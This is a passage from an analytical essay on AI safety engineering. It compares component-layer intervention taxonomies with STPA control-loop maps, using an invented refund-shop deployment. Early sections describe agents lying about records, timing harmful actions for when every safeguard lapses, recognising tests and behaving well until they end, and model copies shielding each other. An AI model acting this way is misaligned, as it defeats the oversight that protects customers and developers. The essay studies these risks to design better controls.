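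The two causes may need different remedies, though. Checking whether the record has changed would catch the stale summary but not the lie, since an agent can lie about an unchanged record. To catch the lie, the pharmacist would need to get the test results directly from the laboratory's system. An analyst who stops after finding the accidental cause could therefore recommend a safeguard that doesn't protect against the deliberate one.

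Intent can also make a rare combination of weaknesses much more dangerous. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day under three independent safeguards, each of which is ineffective on 5% of tasks. All three are ineffective on one task in 8,000 (0.05³ = 1/8,000), or about once every eight days. If the agent makes a harmful mistake at random on one task in 1,000, a mistake will occur while all three are ineffective about once in 22 years. But an agent that could tell when all three were ineffective, and saved its harmful action for that moment, would wait only about eight days.

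STPA handles this better than methods that multiply failure rates, because its definition of a hazard assumes worst-case conditions. Analysts don't have to discard a scenario because it is unlikely to happen by chance. But they do have to think of it, and their diagram has to show how the parts connect. An analyst who drew the agents in the Hugging Face attack as isolated from one another, as OpenAI intended, would have left out the most important connection, the shared software service. A capable agent can search the real system for connections missing from the diagram. Barrett and colleagues accept that no method guarantees finding every hazard.

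Barrett and colleagues offer one reason for optimism. People have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of employees who are collectively far more capable than she is, so a controller doesn't always have to be cleverer than what it controls. But they also point out that an AI could differ from employees in its speed and in how well its deception scales. Employees also have different interests from one another, and some will report a colleague's fraud. Copies of one model may be less likely to expose one another, so checks that work in a company may not work on them.

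### Can the model's own aims secure safety?

A defender of the model-level view could argue that outside controls will eventually fail against a sufficiently capable agent, and that only its own aims can then make it safe. On this view, an agent that aims to do what its developer intended won't look for gaps in the safeguards, but each new safeguard only delays an agent with other aims. Barrett and colleagues include unintended goals in their table as a cause of lost control, but they set aside alignment, the question of how to give a model the right goals. They also say it is an open question whether their framework can apply to artificial general intelligence.

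The argument is persuasive for an agent that can defeat every control its developer could build, but it doesn't show that controls are useless against less capable agents. For instance, the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code was a control outside the model. Nobody knows exactly when outside controls will stop being enough, and until then they can protect people from a model whose training went wrong.

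Relying on a model's aims is also difficult in practice because developers can't yet verify them. Barrett and colleagues describe a developer who wants a model to pursue one goal while its training rewards a slightly different one, and whose tests don't distinguish the two. The imaginary refund shop could have this problem. Its owner wants the model to pay valid complaints, but the model may have learned to pay convincing ones. If every convincing complaint in 1,000 tests is also valid, both goals produce the same answers, and another 1,000 tests of the same kind won't show which goal the model learned.

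The shop could add complaints that are convincing but false. This would expose a model that had simply learned the wrong goal, but it might miss one that recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. Carlucci and colleagues don't think current tests of what models tend to do are reliable enough to use in estimates of this risk. Interpretability research may one day let developers check a model's goals by examining its internals, but those deciding whether to release a model now can't count on that.

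The two claims are compatible, and together they are worrying. Good aims may be necessary for a very capable agent, but a developer can't yet show that the agent has them, and this lack of proof doesn't make outside controls any stronger. If an agent might be able to defeat its controls and nobody can check its aims, the developer has no sound basis for calling it safe. Training it to have good aims is still worthwhile, because the training may succeed even if nobody can prove it. But the developer shouldn't remove safeguards or widen the agent's permissions on the assumption that the training succeeded.

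In STPA, training is a control action, and a reliable way to check a model's aims would count as feedback. An analyst can show that the developer lacks this feedback and explain which decisions depend on it. But analyzing the control structure can't supply that feedback, because doing so takes research on models.

Barrett and colleagues argue that drawing a control structure for something no one can control could still help designers realise that they are about to build such a thing, and that they shouldn't. STPA can show that a proposed design depends entirely on information the agent could falsify, though it can't prove that no safe design exists. Someone at the company would then have to call a halt, but Carlucci and colleagues found that pausing the AI's work was one of the actions with no named owner.

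## How a map can record interactions

A company can give someone the power to halt an AI deployment, and a component-layer map can list that power as an intervention. Whether it prevents harm depends on how soon that person learns about a problem, which this kind of map usually doesn't record. A map organised by control loop would record that timing but leave out other things. Sorting the same eight interventions both ways makes the differences easier to see.

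### Eight interventions by component and layer

The map by Saeri and colleagues is a good one to try because its 23 subcategories cover much more than the model. The third column gives the subcategory that best fits each intervention, based on the map's definitions and examples. Saeri and colleagues didn't sort these eight interventions, and another reader could reasonably place some of them elsewhere.

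| Intervention | Component or layer | Closest subcategory | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model | Model alignment | Good |
| Interpretability audits | Model | Testing and auditing | Good |
| Limits on tool permissions | Scaffold | Model safety engineering | Loose |
| Caps on reviewers' workload | People | Perhaps risk management | Poor |
| Re-testing safeguards after a model upgrade | Model and scaffold | Testing and auditing | Loose |
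| Staged release | Deployment | Staged deployment | Good |
| Incident reporting | Governance | Incident reporting | Good |
| A named person who can halt a deployment | Organisation | Board structure and oversight, or incident response | Split |

Tool permissions can go under "model safety engineering", which includes ways to restrict capabilities, although the limit is in the software around the model. They don't fit under "access management", because its definition covers who may use an AI system rather than which tools the system may use. Workload caps have no natural place. The governance category mentions human oversight in general, but none of its subcategories covers how much work a reviewer can handle.

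Re-testing fits under testing, but that heading leaves out the most important part, which is that a new model should trigger the test. Two of the 16 entries that Saeri and colleagues couldn't place raise similar issues. One covers maintenance, updates and retraining, and the other covers compatibility testing when a company integrates an AI system.

The person who can halt a deployment is relevant to two categories. The examples under "board structure" include the power to veto a deployment, and those under "incident response" include emergency shutdown procedures. A company could have both in place even if the executive with the veto had never seen the shutdown procedures.

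The four interventions that fit badly all depend on how several parts work together. A list of eight can easily contain a larger share of these cases than the field does, so four out of eight is not a reliable estimate of how often the map fails. The map also makes gaps easy to see. Data governance accounts for 57 of its 831 entries, and none of the eight interventions belongs there, so a firm that relied on these eight would quickly see from the map that it had done nothing about data.

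### The same eight by control loop

Sorting interventions by control loop requires a particular deployment, because the controllers and their feedback differ between deployments. Suppose the refund shop rents its model from a developer and at first uses its agent for a tenth of refund requests. The manager has replaced her target of forty decisions an hour with a limit of twenty for the clerk.

| Intervention | Who controls what | Control action | Feedback | How fast |
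|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer controls what the model will do | Train it to refuse certain requests | Test results and reports of abuse | Months |
| Interpretability audits | The developer controls which model customers get | Release, retrain or withhold it | Auditors' findings about its internals | Weeks |
| Limits on tool permissions | The shop's engineer controls what the agent can do | Cap each refund at £100 | A log of payments | The cap works at once; changing it takes a day |
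| Caps on reviewers' workload | The manager controls the clerk's pace | Allow at most 20 decisions an hour | Number of decisions, and how often the clerk opens the order record | The next shift |
| Re-testing safeguards after a model upgrade | The engineer controls which model version runs | Keep the old version until the safeguards pass | The developer's notice of the upgrade, then test results | Two days |
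| Staged release | The manager controls how many requests go to the agent | Widen or narrow the release | Complaints and wrong refunds | Two weeks per stage |
| Incident reporting | The developer controls the model in every shop | Fix it or warn other customers | The shop's report | Days or weeks |
| A named person who can halt a deployment | The duty manager controls whether the agent runs | Switch it off | A payment report every morning | Minutes to act, but up to a day to find out |

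Audits and incident reports are feedback, so they reduce risk only if somebody acts on them, whereas the £100 cap works even if nobody reads the payment log. The component-layer table doesn't show this difference.

The last row shows why the duty manager's authority isn't enough. Suppose a faulty upgrade causes five wrong refunds an hour, starting just after the morning report. By the end of an eight-hour shift, the shop has paid 40 wrong refunds, worth up to £4,000, and she still doesn't know. If the payment log alerted her within 12 minutes, the shop would pay about one.

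Two sensible interventions can also conflict. Suppose the shop gets 600 refund requests a day, so the agent handles 60 at first. The clerk can review 160 in eight hours. If the manager widens the release to half of all requests, the agent sends the clerk 300 a day and the backlog grows by 140 a day. The manager then has to hire a second clerk, narrow the release or give up the workload cap. Someone using the component-layer map could adopt both interventions without noticing the conflict, because staged release is under "deployment" and the cap is under "people", if the map includes it at all. The control-loop table makes the conflict easier to find, although a diagram with an arrow from the release to the clerk's queue would work better.

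The control-loop table hides other things. Refusal training appears as a single row, listed as slow, although improving it could help thousands of shops. The table wouldn't help a researcher train better refusals, and it doesn't show that the shop has neglected its data.

### Maps that reach beyond the model

Several published maps try to include the model's surroundings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents four problems as ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Its reason for including systemic safety is close to Leveson's view. It argues that a machine-learning system is more likely to fail or be misdirected when its larger context is "insecure or turbulent".

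However, they limit the category to research that applies machine learning to such hazards. They suggest using it to patch insecure code, detect cyberattacks and help institutions make better decisions, for example by forecasting events. None of the eight interventions clearly belongs there. A workload cap concerns the context in which an AI system operates, but setting one doesn't require machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that policy and governance work will be essential too. They concentrated on technical research because they expected most of their readers to do it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) later used the same category for software security, such as running AI systems in secure environments.

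Hendrycks and colleagues record some relations in their text, but their four headings don't show them. They say software that warns operators about unusual behaviour should raise few false alarms, because too many would wear the operators out. This connects the software's design to the attention of the people who use it. They also explain that alignment depends partly on robustness, since a model in training can exploit errors in whatever scores its behaviour.

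*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws directly on Leveson. Its map sorts evaluations, instead of interventions, into three layers. For misinformation, a capability evaluation would measure how often an AI system produces false statements. A human interaction evaluation would test whether people believe them, which may depend on how clearly the product labels AI-generated content. A systemic impact evaluation would look at effects such as a loss of trust in the media, which depend partly on whether a society has good fact-checkers.

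They write that the layers interact and can feed back into one another. For instance, the opinions of the people who label training data can influence what an AI system does. But when they surveyed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023, they coded each one by its type of output, the risk it addressed and its layer. None of these codes records how the result of one evaluation affects the meaning of another.

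The survey found few evaluations of human interaction or systemic impact, and 75% of all the evaluations tested text. Sorting evaluations into categories makes such gaps easy to see. But Weidinger and colleagues say that teams can work on all three layers at once, so somebody has to combine the results. In the refund shop, three teams could each evaluate one layer well and still miss the double refund.

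Saeri and colleagues built their taxonomy by sorting interventions from a few documents, trying the draft on a new document and revising it, three times in all. People did the final sorting, because language models sometimes invented, merged or left out entries. The result is far from centred on the model:

| Category | Entries | Share of 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
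| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% |

Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 entries, while model alignment has nine. These figures count mentions in the 13 documents and don't measure how important something is or how many companies do it. They also differ greatly from the counts of research papers, which centre on the model. So a component-layer map can cover organisations extensively and still leave out the links between its entries.

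*When AI Fails, What Works?* extends this taxonomy with more categories. A language model assigned up to five labels to each of 6,893 news articles that mentioned a response to an AI incident. About 40% of the 23,994 labels were for the new subcategories, many of which cover real responses that previously had no obvious place, such as withdrawing a feature. But one new category, "avoidance and denial", covers companies that reject responsibility, which the paper describes as a way to limit liability more than to reduce harm. A taxonomy can therefore cover more of what companies do without covering more interventions. Researchers could also use the multiple labels to see which responses tend to occur together. This would be a weak relation between entries, since a fine and an apology can follow the same incident without affecting each other.

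The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project behind Saeri and colleagues' map, also has a prototype called the AI Risk Navigator. It connects risks, incidents, governance documents and interventions, so a user may be able to go from a risk to ways of reducing it. The project's overview mentions no links between interventions, which the shop would need to spot the conflict between its release plan and its workload cap. Saeri and colleagues do suggest that researchers study how interventions by different organisations reinforce or counteract each other. They also intend to revise the taxonomy after a systematic review, so a later version could include links between interventions.

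Dung and Mai come closest to a map of relations. With their table of seven alignment techniques, a reader can compare any of the 21 pairs to see which weaknesses the two techniques share. They also discuss which techniques developers can combine. Debate and iterated amplification, for example, are hard to add to current training because they assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out the social side of safety, so their table doesn't include the clerk or the duty manager. But their method could work more widely, because it records relations without an entry for every pair.

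### What a control-structure map costs

A map based on control structures can show many of these relations, but it describes only one deployment. Barrett and colleagues note that the specific hazards depend on the control structure and the details of the design. If another shop let its agent pay refunds under £20 without a clerk, the workload cap would matter less and the payment cap would matter more, so the first shop's table could mislead the second shop's owner.

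The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Rismani and colleagues chose their boundaries partly by what information they had and where people said they had some control. For the storyboard tool, they thought a boundary around all use of the tool would be too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around the making and publishing of one storyboard, which an artist can influence through the prompts and the decision to publish. In the refund shop, leaving the developer outside the boundary would remove three of the eight rows.

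Control-structure maps also grow quickly, whereas a component-layer map needs only one new line for each new intervention. If the shop has ten control actions, an analyst using STPA has to consider four ways in which each could be unsafe, which makes 40 questions. Checking each question in five contexts would raise the total to 200, and repeating this for twenty different deployments would raise it to 4,000. A model upgrade could reopen many of these questions.

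A control-structure map would also be less useful to researchers looking for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues can suggest that a student build a better detector for unusual behaviour and test it on a benchmark. The refund shop's map mostly shows changes for the shop's own staff to make, such as sending payment alerts sooner or hiring another clerk. These changes may prevent more harm there than a new detector would, but few researchers could publish a paper about them.

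### Three ways to improve a component-layer map

The easiest remedy is to add categories. For example, workload caps would fit in a subcategory for the working conditions of human reviewers. New categories mainly help funders and others who survey the whole field, since they want to see every intervention once and notice which areas are empty. A category called "interactions" would help them less. It could include workload caps and re-testing, but it wouldn't show what either interacts with, and a funder who had paid for one project in it might think the subject was covered.

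Another option is to keep the categories and give each entry a field for what it assumes about other components, as engineers do in assume-guarantee contracts. A field for what the intervention changes would make the assumptions easier to use:

| Entry | Assumes | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Someone checks the results before each new stage | The number of cases that people review |
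| Caps on reviewers' workload | The number of cases stays within the reviewers' capacity | How long each case takes and how long customers wait |
| Re-testing safeguards after a model upgrade | The developer announces upgrades in advance | When the new model comes into use |
| A named person who can halt a deployment | A warning reaches that person in time | Whether the service is available |

A manager who read the first two rows would see that staged release changes something the workload cap depends on. A team could write a short list of assumptions for each of the 831 entries, so the map's editors wouldn't need to describe all 344,865 pairs, which would be impossible.

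This remedy would be most useful to the engineers and managers who choose and combine interventions, and to auditors, who could check whether the assumptions hold. But a general map can only refer to "the reviewers' capacity" without giving a figure, so each organization has to work out its own. The editors would also need a fixed vocabulary, because entries that describe the same thing in different words are hard to match. Saeri and colleagues found that even common terms such as "red teaming" and "risk management" mean different things in different documents. As with contracts, the fields would contain only the assumptions that somebody had thought of.

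STPA could help find the others. Mylius suggests using it to "complement or check coverage" of existing methods such as model evaluations and emergency procedures. The editors of a map could similarly run STPA on a few typical deployments, such as a customer-service agent, a coding agent and a medical adviser, and then look for each resulting constraint in the map.

For example, none of Saeri and colleagues' subcategories clearly covers the invented prescription service's rule against approving a draft based on an outdated record. "Data governance" is about acquiring, curating and using data, and "post-deployment monitoring" is about tracking behaviour and its effects. The editors could add an entry for checking that information is still current when a person approves an AI system's proposal. The entry would state the assumption that the software receives every change to the record.

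This check would mainly serve map maintainers and the regulators and standards bodies who turn maps into requirements. It needs trained analysts and probably weeks of work for each deployment. The choice of deployments determines which gaps the maintainers can find, so a map checked only against single agents might still miss hazards in a team of nine agents. A company with an unusual product would still need its own analysis.

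Adding assumptions to the map's entries and checking the map with STPA would work well together, because each analysis would produce assumptions to add. The editors could start with existing analyses, such as those by Rismani and colleagues, and with Carlucci and colleagues' study of a coding agent. That study found that no one was responsible for pausing the AI's work, so the map's entry for pausing or shutting down an AI system should state that it assumes someone has the authority to do it.
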